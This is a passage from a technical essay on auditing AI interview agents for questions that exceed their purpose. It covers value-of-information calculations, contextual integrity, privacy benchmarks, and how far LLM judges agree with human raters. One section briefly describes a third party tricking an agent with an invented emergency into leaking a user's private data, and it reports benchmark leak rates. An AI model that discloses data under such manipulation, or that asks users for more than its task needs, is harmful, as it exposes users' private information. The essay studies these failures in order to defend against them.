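If the agent asks nothing, it should recommend the programme, which has an expected utility of 8.4. Suppose instead that it asks about snoring, which 90% of people with apnoea report and 20% of those without. Then 34% of users will say they snore (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). By Bayes' rule, the chance of apnoea is 53% for a user who snores (0.18 ÷ 0.34) and 3% for one who doesn't. Referral is the better action when that chance exceeds 5/12, or about 42%, so the agent should refer the snorers and recommend the programme to everyone else. The expected utility is 7.12 for snorers and 9.76 for the others, which averages to 0.34 × 7.12 + 0.66 × 9.76, or 8.86. Asking the question therefore raises expected utility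 by 8.86 − 8.4 = 0.46.

The employer's name is worth 0. Whatever the user answers, her chance of apnoea stays at 20% and the agent still advises the programme.

The value of a question also depends on the information the agent already has. If only 5% of users had apnoea, a user who snores would have a 19% chance of having it, which is too low to justify a referral, so asking about snoring would also be worth 0. *LAVOIR* (2026), which trains a model to choose its questions by this measure, notes that the value of any question falls to zero as a well-calibrated model becomes certain. The component trained to estimate this value did not learn this by itself for cases unlike its training data. An agent may therefore keep asking after it has enough information simply because it overestimates what another answer would add.

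A fact can also affect the outcome without affecting what the agent should do. If the user has slept badly for ten years, the programme may be less likely to help her, but it could still be the best option available. Asking how long the problem has lasted would then be unnecessary, even though the answer predicts the outcome.

### Whether agents ask for what they need

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested necessity directly. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Some facts are missing from the agent's records, and the agent can learn them only by asking a simulated person specific questions. The researchers modelled this person's style of answering on 79 sessions with 19 human participants.

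Because these are mathematical planning problems, a solver can calculate how much each missing fact matters. It compares the problem with the fact true and with it false, and finds the plan with the best worst-case result across the two. The remaining loss is the fact's *regret*. If the same plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't require an estimate of how likely the fact is to be true.

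In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best plan depends on whether vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not on whether vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The researchers call the second fact a "twin" because it sounds as important as the first but doesn't affect the plan. An agent that understands its task should ask about vehicle 1's deadline more often than vehicle 2's.

The agents learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than the twins. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. A fourth model asked almost no questions. On the larger tasks, the models no longer favored the relevant facts. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions per task on most of these and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Every model did far better when it received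 all the facts at the start, so a lack of planning ability doesn't explain most of the failures.

These agents asked many unnecessary questions even though they had no reason to collect surplus data, so a single unnecessary question is weak evidence that an agent has a hidden objective. A strict test of necessity is possible in this benchmark because a solver can list every possible plan for two vehicles, but nobody has a comparable model of what a counsellor should do next.

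### The cost of an answer

One objection to this measure is that it would justify almost any question. The value of information can't be negative for an agent that reasons well, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is also rarely exactly 0 in practice. The employer's name had no value in the example above because the agent had only two possible actions. A real agent can adjust its advice in many small ways, and it might learn from the name that the user works night shifts or has insurance that covers a sleep clinic. By the same reasoning, her income, religion and home address would also have some value.

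To decide whether a question is worth asking, an agent must subtract the burden on the user from the value of the answer. Dong and colleagues deduct a fixed amount per question for the user's time and effort. With this rule, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. But effort is the wrong measure for detecting questions that go beyond an agent's purpose, because a user can type her salary as quickly as her bedtime, though her salary is more private. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, subtracts a separate penalty for privacy.

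Suppose the employer's name has a value of 0.05 because it hints at night shifts, and disclosing it does the user 0.2 of harm. Asking for it then has a net value of −0.15. Asking "Do you work nights?" gives the agent the same 0.05 and might do only 0.01 of harm, so it is worth asking. Once the user has answered it, the employer's name adds nothing. An auditor should therefore compare a question with the least revealing question that would serve the same purpose.

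The result depends on who chooses the numbers. If the operator sells leads to insurers and counts that revenue as utility, the question about income becomes very valuable, so only the user's benefit from the stated purpose should count. The harm of disclosure is harder to settle because people disagree about what is private. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by calculating how large the harm would have to be to change the verdict. The question about snoring is worth asking if the harm is below 0.46, whereas a question worth 0.01 is justified only if the harm is almost zero.

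Subtracting drawbacks from benefits has another weakness, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any drawback. Tang, Cao and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit. Their agent may choose only among actions it has authority to take, however useful the others would be, although it may ask for permission. Under the same rule, there are some questions an agent may not ask, however useful the answers would be, and deciding which ones requires a theory of appropriateness.

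### The norms of the setting

The most widely used theory is *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about an infection still has her privacy, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer.

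Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the subject (whom the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the conditions under which the information passes). When the insomnia agent asks about medication, the user is both sender and subject, the operator is the recipient, and the principle might be that she answers in confidence to get help with her sleep. If the agent asks for her partner's name, the subject is now the partner, who isn't in the conversation. If managers can read the transcripts, the recipient and the principle change even if the wording of the question doesn't.

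Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, stress that leaving out any one parameter makes the analysis inconclusive. They add that a flow that breaks an established norm is not necessarily wrong, because norms can be outdated or fail to anticipate a new technology. The theory then requires assessing who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the aims of the setting. An automated agent that asks about suicidal thoughts at three in the morning may depart from established practice and still pass that assessment.

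The norms for chatbots are often unclear. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation received their past conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate participants found the sharing. The recipient had no detectable effect, even between a hospital and a big technology company, and neither did the purpose, even between research and advertising.

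This finding is hard to reconcile with a theory that makes the recipient one of its five parameters. One explanation Tran and colleagues offer is that participants objected to all such sharing, whoever received the data. The scenarios also concerned past conversations, and people might care more about purpose while an agent is asking them something. The finding is still a reason for auditors to ask users about norms instead of guessing them.

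### Tests of what an agent reveals

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) were among the first to build the theory into an AI agent. Their agent holds a user's personal data and answers a third party's questions while running an errand, such as booking a restaurant table. In the theory's terms, the agent is the sender, the user is the subject and the third party is the recipient. The information type is whatever the third party requests, and the transmission principle is that the third party asked for it. Bagdasarian and colleagues considered social norms too hard to specify, so they replaced them with short instructions, such as to share information that can help with the task.

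A third party could trick an ordinary agent into revealing private data by inventing an emergency, such as an alien invasion. After one such message, an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected only 45% of private data, down from 94%. AirGapAgent adds a separate model that selects the data the task requires before the agent talks to anyone. The agent never sees the rest, so it can't be tricked into revealing it, and protection stayed at 97%.

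Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that treating anything irrelevant to the task as private reduces contextual integrity to data minimisation. They found that eight of the nine studies they reviewed replaced the theory's idea of privacy with a narrower one, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or complying with a statute.

Some later work still merges necessity with appropriateness. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains models to withhold information and defines what a model may disclose as the smallest set sufficient for the task. Under that definition, it would be acceptable for an employer's agent to ask the question about cocaine. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates the two, requiring each disclosure to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task.

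Most of the newer tests also judge what an agent reveals. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents access to a user's calendar, messages and notes and asked them to write to someone. Each of the 117 scenarios lists items the message must include and items it must leave out. On average, the agents leaked forbidden information in 67.9% of scenarios. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, so the figure is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they fail in everyday use. Leak rates differed widely even among agents that did the task well, with Claude Opus 4.7 leaking in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%.

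### Applying the theory to questions

When an agent asks a question, the user becomes the sender and decides what to share, and the operator receives it through the agent. An auditor who knows all the data an agent holds can mark each item as allowed or forbidden. To assess a question, however, the auditor has to judge the answers it invites, which may go well beyond its wording. For example, "Tell me about home" doesn't mention a partner, debts or illness, but it could lead the user to disclose all three.

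Follow-up questions make this harder because they can draw out what a user's first answer withheld. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had language models write replies that protected a user's private information, then had a simulated recipient, which was not instructed to probe, respond twice. When the first reply used a vague description in place of the private fact, two ordinary follow-ups raised the rate at which an observer could work out that fact by 11.8 percentage points on average. Leaving the fact out altogether worked better, but the rate still rose by 8.3 points. Similarly, a user who tells the insomnia agent that she works "in finance" has sensibly limited her answer, but the follow-up "Which bank?" can lead her to name her employer. An auditor should therefore judge each follow-up as a separate question.

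A question can also do harm when the user reveals nothing. Gumusel and colleagues point out that power plays an important role in what Solove calls interrogation. A test that counted only what the user disclosed would not detect the pressure on someone who refused to answer.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, come closer to judging a request. They simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the asker was entitled to it. For example, a shopper comparing laptops in an online chat has no reason to ask for another shopper's home address, and neither does a courier's employee in the same chat. After a purchase, the shop needs the buyer's address, but only its delivery team, not its marketing staff, should ask for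 it.

In the basic set-up, the models always gave the information to askers who had both a need and a suitable role, and never to askers who had neither. They disclosed it improperly more often to askers with a real need but the wrong role than to askers with a suitable role but no reason in the conversation to ask. A real need apparently makes an improper question more persuasive. A test of necessity alone would have the same weakness, because it would approve the marketing staff's question about the address. The study still scores the response rather than the question, and its improper askers were instructed to obtain the information, so it can't show how often an ordinary agent asks improperly.

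*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents MyPhoneBench, a benchmark that scores an agent's requests for sensitive data. The agent is given a task in a mock phone app, such as booking a medical appointment, and must request permission before it uses sensitive data. One form requires the user's insurance provider but makes the insurance number optional. An agent that requests the number loses points, and the penalty increases as the request goes from plausible to unnecessary to forbidden. The simulated user always agrees, so the score depends only on the agent's restraint. These requests concern data already stored on the phone, and a form is much easier to score than a conversation. The graded penalty would still transfer well, because many questions in a conversation are plausible but not strictly needed.

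Tests like these also need to penalise agents that say too little. Goel and Gurevych include items that the agent must share, because an agent that wrote nothing would otherwise get a perfect privacy score. A benchmark for interviewing agents would likewise need a list of questions that the agent must ask. Without one, an insomnia agent could get the top score without finding out that the user snores.

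### Hard cases

Some legitimate questions fit the three properties badly.

| Kind of question | Topically relevant? | Necessary? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport ("How has your week been?") | Loosely | Not for the advice | Usually |
| Suicide risk | Indirectly | Yes, if the agent can act on the answer | Yes, if help is available |
| Ethnicity | No | Not for this user's advice | If optional and explained |
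| Exploratory probe in an interview | Often unclear in advance | Depends on the research question | Within the agreed subject |
| Daytime sleepiness | Yes | Sometimes only with other answers | Yes |

**Rapport.** People talk more openly to someone who shows an interest in them, so a question can help the conversation even if the agent makes no use of the answer. Tang and colleagues write in their survey of proactive agents that an answer that changes nothing has no positive information value, but that asking may still have a "politeness, commitment, or relational effect". If rapport comes from the asking, the agent doesn't need a revealing answer. For example, "How has your week been?" lets the user choose what to say, while "What's your partner's name?" creates little extra warmth and obtains a fact about someone else.

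Rapport can also be the reason for collecting data. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) describes a system that creates an AI persona to suit each user. An agent first talks with the user about a concern. It is instructed to be empathetic, to give no advice or emotional support, and to draw out background such as age, occupation and daily routines. The answers change what the system does next, so the questions are necessary for building the persona. Whether they fit the stated purpose depends on what the user was told. The questions go beyond that purpose if she came for advice about her concern and didn't know about the persona.

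A question about suicide risk can be valuable even though nearly everyone will say no and get the same advice as before, because the value of information also depends on how much is at stake for the few who say yes. Suppose 1% of users are at serious risk. For them, continuing the sleep programme has a utility of −200 and a crisis referral has a utility of 8, while for everyone else the utilities are 10 and 5. If 70% of those at risk say yes, and 2% of the others do, the question has a value of about 1.36. That is nearly three times the value of the question about snoring, although 97% of users would answer no. But if the agent can't refer anyone or alert a person, the answer can't change what it does, so the question's value is 0.

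*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), in its account of contextual integrity, notes that norms can require a flow of information as well as forbid one. A clinic's intake bot could violate the norms of health care by never asking about suicidal thoughts, though a shopping assistant that asked every customer about them would violate the norms of its own setting.

A user's ethnicity would not normally change the insomnia agent's advice to that user, but the operator may want to ask about it for the fairness checks that Biega and Finck mention. The answer could then affect the operator's decisions about future users, which is a separate purpose that the operator should state separately. The operator can ask after the advice is complete, make the question optional, and store the answer apart from the conversation. A research interview is different because comparing groups may be part of the study's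 stated purpose.

**Exploratory probes.** An interviewer who says "Can you tell me more about that?" hopes to hear something nobody predicted, so there is no list of possible answers to average over. An alternative is to measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, regardless of how the answer is used. *LAVOIR* traces this measure, called expected information, to Lindley in 1956. The uncertainty has to be about a particular research question, because otherwise the measure would favour the most identifying questions. If a user could work for any of 1,000 equally likely employers, the employer's name carries about 10 bits of information, while her answer about snoring carries less than one bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

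A study can limit an agent's probing by writing down its research questions first. A probe is necessary if a plausible answer could change what the study concludes about one of them. The follow-ups in Anthropic's interviews that led from email to home life meet this test. The agent may still misjudge what is worth pursuing. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates agents that choose which information to seek, and acknowledges that it lets the agent decide what is worth pursuing, although the information may be valuable to other people instead. In an interview study, those people are the researchers, who can check the agent's judgment by reading a sample of its probes.

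A question that is worthless alone can be useful when combined with a later one. Suppose 10% of users have apnoea, and a report of snoring raises the chance to 33%. If 60% of people with apnoea and 30% of others doze off during the day, a report of dozing raises the chance to 18%. Neither answer alone reaches the 42% that would justify a referral. If the two symptoms are otherwise unrelated, a user who reports both has a 50% chance of apnoea, and the agent should refer her. The pair of questions is worth about 0.11.

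Ask2Decide gives real calculations of this kind. In the task with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 if the agent knows only its original records, and 0.141 once it knows the other missing facts. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An auditor who tests questions one at a time could therefore reject a useful question or approve one that other answers have already made redundant.

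But "it may be useful later" can justify any question. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of data minimisation for agents, since an agent may not know at the start of a task what data it will need. Asking questions in the right order often helps. The insomnia agent can ask everyone about snoring and ask only the snorers about dozing off. This keeps the full value of the pair and spares 73% of users the second question. Similarly, an agent that might need to know a user's income can wait until the user asks what a treatment costs.

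## Scoring each question against the purpose

An auditor who has a transcript and a stated purpose still needs a way to score the questions one by one. An early automatic measure scored the answers instead. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Effective Interview Chatbots*, described a tool that reads a chatbot's test interviews and tells its designer what to improve. One of its measures is the *privacy intrusion rate*, calculated for each interview question and averaged over users:

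privacy intrusion rate = sensitive words in the user's replies ÷ all words in the user's replies

Google's Data Loss Prevention software picks out the sensitive words, such as a social security number. Han and colleagues applied the measure to chatbots that asked people about the pandemic, with questions such as "Where are you located?" In every group of chatbots, about one word in five counted as sensitive (averages of 0.20 to 0.22), although the researchers thought the questions drew out little private information. The scores may be high because the replies averaged only six or seven words. If the software counts only the name of the city, a user who answers "Boston" scores 1, while one who writes "I live in Boston with my two kids and a dog" scores 0.09 despite revealing more.

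The rate has worse problems as a test for off-purpose questions. It doesn't depend on the agent's purpose, so an answer about medication counts against the insomnia agent as much as against a shopping assistant. It also doesn't depend on what the agent asked. If the agent asks for the user's income and she replies "I'd rather not say", the rate is 0, but if she volunteers her diagnosis, the rate goes up. In the study, none of the ten designers who revised the chatbot made a change aimed at ethics. One reworded the question about location to say that the city would be enough, which is a good repair, but he did so because the tool warned that the chatbot kept repeating itself.

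### A test in five steps

A better test examines each question. The auditor first writes down the purpose, the actions the agent can take, and the facts each action depends on. The insomnia agent can advise a sleep programme, refer the user to a doctor or direct her to a crisis service, so its list of facts would include bedtimes, caffeine, snoring and thoughts of self-harm. The auditor should write the list before reading any transcripts, because after reading a friendly conversation about work it is easy to think of a reason why the agent needed to ask about the user's employer. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) took a similar precaution in *What Makes a Good Response?*, which studied 343 interviews from 14 research projects. They wrote down three to five research questions for each project without including the project's findings.

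The second step is to extract every question, including those without a question mark. "Tell me about your partner" is a request, and "I could tailor this if I knew where you work" is an offer that asks for the employer's name. One message can also contain several questions, as many did in Zhang and colleagues' voice interviews, where an auditor who counted turns would have missed at least 66 questions. Setting a minimum length can also cause an auditor to miss short questions. Ivey, Field and Xiao started a new excerpt only when the interviewer said more than four words, so that an encouraging "mmmm" would not split an answer in two. That suited their study of answers, but in an audit the same rule would make "Which bank?" part of the user's reply.

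Each extracted question needs enough of the conversation around it to make sense. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, studied 14 interviews about how people find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Of the 146 follow-up questions, 71 made sense alone and 144 made sense with at most four earlier turns. Four turns may therefore be enough to understand a question, but may not be enough to judge whether the agent had a reason to ask it, since the user could have given that reason much earlier, for example by mentioning that she works night shifts.

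The auditor then labels the information each question seeks, including whom it concerns and how precise it is. "Who do you work for?" and "Which company is keeping you awake?" should get the same label. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares questions in this way. Before its interviewer asks a question, a language model checks whether an earlier question sought the same information in different words.

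*ChatBench* (2025), a set of conversations in which people worked through test questions with an AI, used a much coarser label. GPT-4o was given the GDPR's definition of personal data and asked whether each participant's conversations contained any. It flagged 3 of 823 participants. The same label would apply to nearly every conversation with the insomnia agent. It also describes what users disclosed, whereas the auditor needs to know what the agent tried to find out.

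In the fourth step, the auditor gives each question separate scores for relevance and necessity. Relevance can run from 0 (unrelated to the purpose) to 2 (directly about it). A necessity score of 0 can mean that no answer would change what the agent should do, 1 that a less revealing question would work as well, and 2 that the agent needs an answer to the question as asked. Here is how an auditor might score six of the insomnia agent's messages.

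| Message | Information sought | Relevance | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you snore?" | User's snoring | 2 | 2 |
| "What did you dream about?" | Content of dreams | 2 | 0 |
| "Tell me about your partner." | Anything about the partner | 1 | 1 |
| "I could tailor this if I knew where you work." | Employer's name | 1 | 1 |
| "Do you use cocaine?" | Drug use | 0 | 2 |
| "Shall I take your income into account?" | Income | 0 | 0 |

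A question is off-purpose if its necessity score is below 2. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because the questions about dreams and cocaine would both get 1 although the agent needs only one of the answers. The relevance score still helps identify questions to recheck, since raters are most likely to make mistakes where the two scores differ. The auditor has to judge separately whether the question is appropriate in its setting and neutrally worded, because neither score covers these.

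An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores text against a written rubric, can do most of the scoring on a large set of transcripts. The last step is to check its scores against people's. Several raters who know the field should score the same sample without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The sample needs enough off-purpose questions, because if it has hardly any, a judge that approved everything would agree with the raters almost perfectly. Ivey, Field and Xiao avoided this problem by choosing 100 excerpts in which each rating was about equally common.

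### What existing judges score

The best-tested relevance judge for interviews scores the participant's answer. Ivey, Field and Xiao developed it to find out which properties of an answer predict that it will contribute to a study's findings. The judge compares an answer with each research question on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 3 (directly addresses it) and keeps the highest score. Relevance to a research question predicted contribution far better than anything else they measured, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54. The next highest was 0.14, for answers that explain why an experience matters to the person. The same language model scored both relevance and contribution, which may have made the link look stronger than it is, but the result held when they changed the model and reworded the prompts.

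Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this judge to compare AI interviewers in *InterviewPlayground*. They changed the scale to 0–2, multiplied each answer's score by its length, and summed the results over the interview. This measure doesn't penalize an off-purpose question, except through the time it takes. In a study of sleep, a 40-word answer about sleep adds 80 points and a 40-word answer about salary adds 0. As with Guven and colleagues' ratings, an unnecessary question can also add points if the answer is relevant, for instance if the agent asks what the user earns and she replies that she lies awake over the mortgage.

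InterviewPlayground also scores the interviewer's own messages for leading questions, unclear questions, supportive remarks, coherence and adaptiveness, but none of these measures assesses whether the interviewer needed the information it asked for. An interviewer gets the top score for adaptiveness if its questions repeatedly build on the participant's specific answers. The insomnia agent could therefore score very well on adaptiveness while moving from worry to work to salary.

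Researchers could still use the environment to test for over-asking. Each simulated participant has 200 invented memories, only six of which concern the study's topic. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five memories closest to it, and a language model uses them to write the reply. Some memories are labeled "sensitive", which makes the participant less likely to share them. Researchers could count the sensitive memories unrelated to the study that each interviewer draws out, which would come much closer to measuring off-purpose questions than the current scores do.

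Simulated participants are a reasonable substitute for people in some respects. Ivey, Liang and colleagues ran five AI interviewers on three topics with 450 people, and then with simulated participants. Across the 15 pairs of studies, results from people and simulated participants correlated at 0.98 for the number of leading questions, but only 0.60 for participants' comfort. When a question made the simulated participants uncomfortable, they tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. People were more likely to keep quiet and report the question afterwards. A test with simulated users could therefore underestimate how long an agent will press a reluctant person.

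Shen and colleagues scored questions against a list of 14 mistakes that interviewers make when finding out what people want from software. The list doesn't include asking for personal data the interviewer doesn't need. Five of the mistakes are failures to follow up, such as not asking about alternatives, and a human analyst found that all 30 questions in the sample made that particular mistake. An interviewer that learned to avoid the mistakes on this list would probably ask more questions, including more unnecessary ones.

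They also asked members of the public to rate how relevant follow-up questions were to the conversation. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o's questions averaged 5.0 and trained interviewers' questions averaged 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. They told the raters to consider whether a question suited the topic and flow of the conversation, so "Who do you work for?" might well score highly after a complaint about work.

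The 2026 studies of AI-led interviews have useful methods but mostly score properties other than whether a question fits the purpose. Zhang and colleagues sorted each of their voice agent's turns by function, for example as an open question, an acknowledgement or a request for more detail. Only 21 of the 428 turns were coded as requests for more detail, which suggests that the agent seldom pressed people, though messages with several questions had a separate code and may have included more of these requests. The categories don't record what information the agent asked for.

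Adeseye and colleagues interviewed 246 people about how they use language models at work. Two researchers independently rated all 3,690 follow-up questions for complexity and reached a weighted kappa of 0.86, so careful human scoring is possible even for a fairly large study. Relevance was rated only by the participants, who each gave one rating after the interview, with an average of 4.41. A single rating for 16 questions can't identify which of them went beyond the interview's purpose.

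In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 people interview a researcher playing the interviewee, while a second interviewer suggested follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. Some of the 17 worried that such a system could cross an interviewee's boundaries, especially with vulnerable people, while a minority thought it might make fewer mistakes than a human. These concerns are mostly about appropriateness, and the study did not score individual questions.

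### How far LLM judges agree with people

Both Ivey studies measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has the same scale as kappa but also works with more than two raters. Three people with experience of qualitative research scored each excerpt, and the researchers compared the judge's score with the median of those three scores.

| Property | People with each other | GPT-5.4 with the median | Gemini 3.1 Pro with the median |
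|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's relevance to a research question | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Answer's relevance to the question just asked | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Leading question | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.70 |
| Unclear question | 0.62 | Not tested | 0.60 |

The first two rows come from Ivey, Field and Xiao and the others from InterviewPlayground, which uses Gemini for all scoring. On these figures, the judges are about as good as another human rater, though the comparison slightly favors them because the median of three people's scores is steadier than one person's score. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. For relevance to a research question, GPT-5.4 narrowly meets the lower threshold and Gemini narrowly misses it.

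The rubric's wording also affects agreement. Averaged over all the properties Ivey, Field and Xiao tested, GPT-5.4's agreement with people was 0.74 with the original prompts and 0.71 and 0.67 with two reworded versions. None of these studies measured agreement on necessity. It may well be lower, because a rater has to imagine how an answer could change the agent's advice, whereas they can judge relevance mostly from the text.

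Ivey, Field and Xiao also examined the 40 cases where the judge and people disagreed most. In 19 of them, the participant used local or specialist language without explaining it, as when Marines referred to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). In 10, the answer was very short, such as "mm-hmm", and the judge scored it lower than people did. Questions can also be very short or contain local or specialist language. An intake bot might ask "Any SI?", meaning suicidal ideation, and a judge that didn't recognise the abbreviation could mark one of the most necessary questions in the interview as off-purpose.

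A model can also agree with a human analyst on most questions while missing every instance of a mistake. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o and the analyst check 30 questions for each of the 14 mistakes. They agreed on 340 of the 420 decisions, or 81% (a kappa of about 0.61). One of the mistakes was asking something the person couldn't answer given their background. The analyst found five such questions and GPT-4o found none. They still agreed on 25 of the 30 questions, or 83%, but GPT-4o's recall and kappa were both 0.

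GPT-4o later wrote 30 questions, with instructions to avoid all 14 mistakes, and then checked them. It again found no off-purpose questions, but this is weak evidence because it had missed all five earlier examples. Since there was only one analyst, some of those five may also have been harmless. A test of off-purpose questions therefore needs several raters and separate figures for recall and false positives.

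Scores based on answers are also biased against ordinary conversation. When Ivey, Field and Xiao grouped interviewers' messages by technique, those meant to build rapport or collect background produced the answers that contributed least to the findings. Answers at the beginning and end of an interview also contributed less. A detector that treated low-contributing answers as a sign of off-purpose questions would therefore flag many greetings and farewells. On average, two people's sets of technique labels for the same message overlapped by only about half, and the judge's overlap with people was almost the same, so an auditor who wants to treat rapport separately can expect disagreement about which questions count.

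### Benchmarks for over-asking

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test whether chatbots ask for more personal information in conversation than a task needs. Several benchmarks cover part of the problem. Ask2Decide, the set of planning tasks described earlier, measures whether agents ask for facts that can't affect a plan, but those facts are about vehicles and rosters. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests how chatbots that remember their users use the information they already have, checking for irrelevant personal details, flattery and repetition.

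MyPhoneBench, by Tang and colleagues, is the closest in design. It tests whether a phone agent makes unnecessary permission requests, fills in optional personal fields, such as a date of birth between two required entries, or re-enters a phone number in an unnecessary box, such as one offering "priority scheduling". Tang and colleagues built the apps, so they know which entries each task requires and can score the agent with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. The apps record everything the agent types, even if it never submits the form.

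All five models overshared, and the most persistent fault was filling in optional fields. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of tasks, but only 47.2% with a privacy score of at least 0.7. Kimi K2.5 had the best average privacy score but completed fewer tasks. These models have since been replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Measuring completion and privacy together remains useful because a weak agent may get a good privacy score only by failing before it reaches the form with the optional fields.

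A conversational version could use the same method. Each task would come with a list of necessary facts, and a simulated user would have both those facts and others that the task doesn't need, such as an employer's name. The score could be the number of unnecessary facts the agent asked for, and an agent that missed a necessary fact would fail. An LLM judge would still have to recognise which facts the agent was asking for, but it would no longer have to decide which ones the task needed. The hardest part would be writing lists that experts accept, particularly for counselling.

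### When off-purpose questions are rare

The hypothetical detector described earlier raised mostly false alarms when off-purpose questions were rare, and a much more accurate one would too. Suppose an agent asks 10,000 questions, of which 1% are off-purpose. A detector with 95% recall finds 95 of the 100 off-purpose questions. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, so its precision is about 16%.

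| Off-purpose questions | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often deployed agents ask off-purpose questions. An agent with instructions to collect sales leads might ask them much more often, which would make the same detector far more precise. For an agent that rarely asks them, reducing false positives improves precision more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, whereas a false-positive rate of 1% would raise it to 49%.

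False flags also accumulate over a conversation. In Guven and colleagues' study, the AI averaged 31 questions per interview and humans averaged 14. If each harmless question has an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, about 80% of harmless 31-question interviews will contain at least one false flag, compared with 51% of 14-question interviews. An operator that treated any flagged interview as a violation would mainly be penalizing its agent for asking many questions.

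Showing that a detector is accurate enough takes a large sample. Suppose raters label 100 questions harmless and the judge flags none of them. The judge's false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit, and at that rate precision would be only 24% when 1% of questions are off-purpose. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 harmless questions with no false flags. The 100 excerpts in each of the Ivey studies were enough to compare the judges with people, but not to establish a rate that low.

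This makes the detector more useful for selecting questions for human review than for making final judgments. At a minute per question, a reviewer could read the 590 flagged questions in about ten hours and would find 95 of the 100 off-purpose questions. Reading all 10,000 would take about 167 hours. A second judge could reduce the work further. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, 90 correct flags and 25 false ones would remain, a precision of 78%. Two language models are unlikely to be that independent, because the same abbreviation may cause errors in both.

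The detector can also compare agents even when most individual flags are wrong. It would flag 5.9% of questions from an agent with 1% off-purpose questions and 14% from an agent with 10%. Over thousands of questions, chance could hardly explain that gap. The comparison fails if the false-positive rate differs between the agents, which is likely if one of them uses more clinical language, so an auditor should measure that rate separately for each kind of agent. If the false-positive rate were 5.9% instead of 5%, an agent that asked no off-purpose questions would be flagged as often as the agent with 1%.

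An operator can also check each question before the agent asks it. The system that Adeseye and colleagues built already checks for repetition this way, and generates a new question when the first one fails. A check for necessity could work the same way. A false alarm would then usually lead only to a slightly different question, which makes low precision easier to accept. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest letting a human interviewer approve, hold or skip each suggested question, though that works only when a person is present.

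Checking takes time, and long pauses already left some participants in Zhang and colleagues' voice interviews unsure whether the agent was still there. The researchers suggest running the checks while the participant is speaking. Some questions should skip the check. A check with a 5% false-positive rate would block the insomnia agent's question about self-harm in one conversation out of 20, and a replacement question about bedtime would not reveal whether the person is at risk.

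## Drift that appears only over a whole conversation

An agent can collect too much information even if each of its questions passes a check. Suppose the insomnia agent asks for the user's date of birth to confirm that she is an adult, her sex because sleep apnoea is more common in men, and her town so that it can suggest a clinic. Each question has a reasonable purpose, but the three answers together may identify her.

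### Harmless answers that combine

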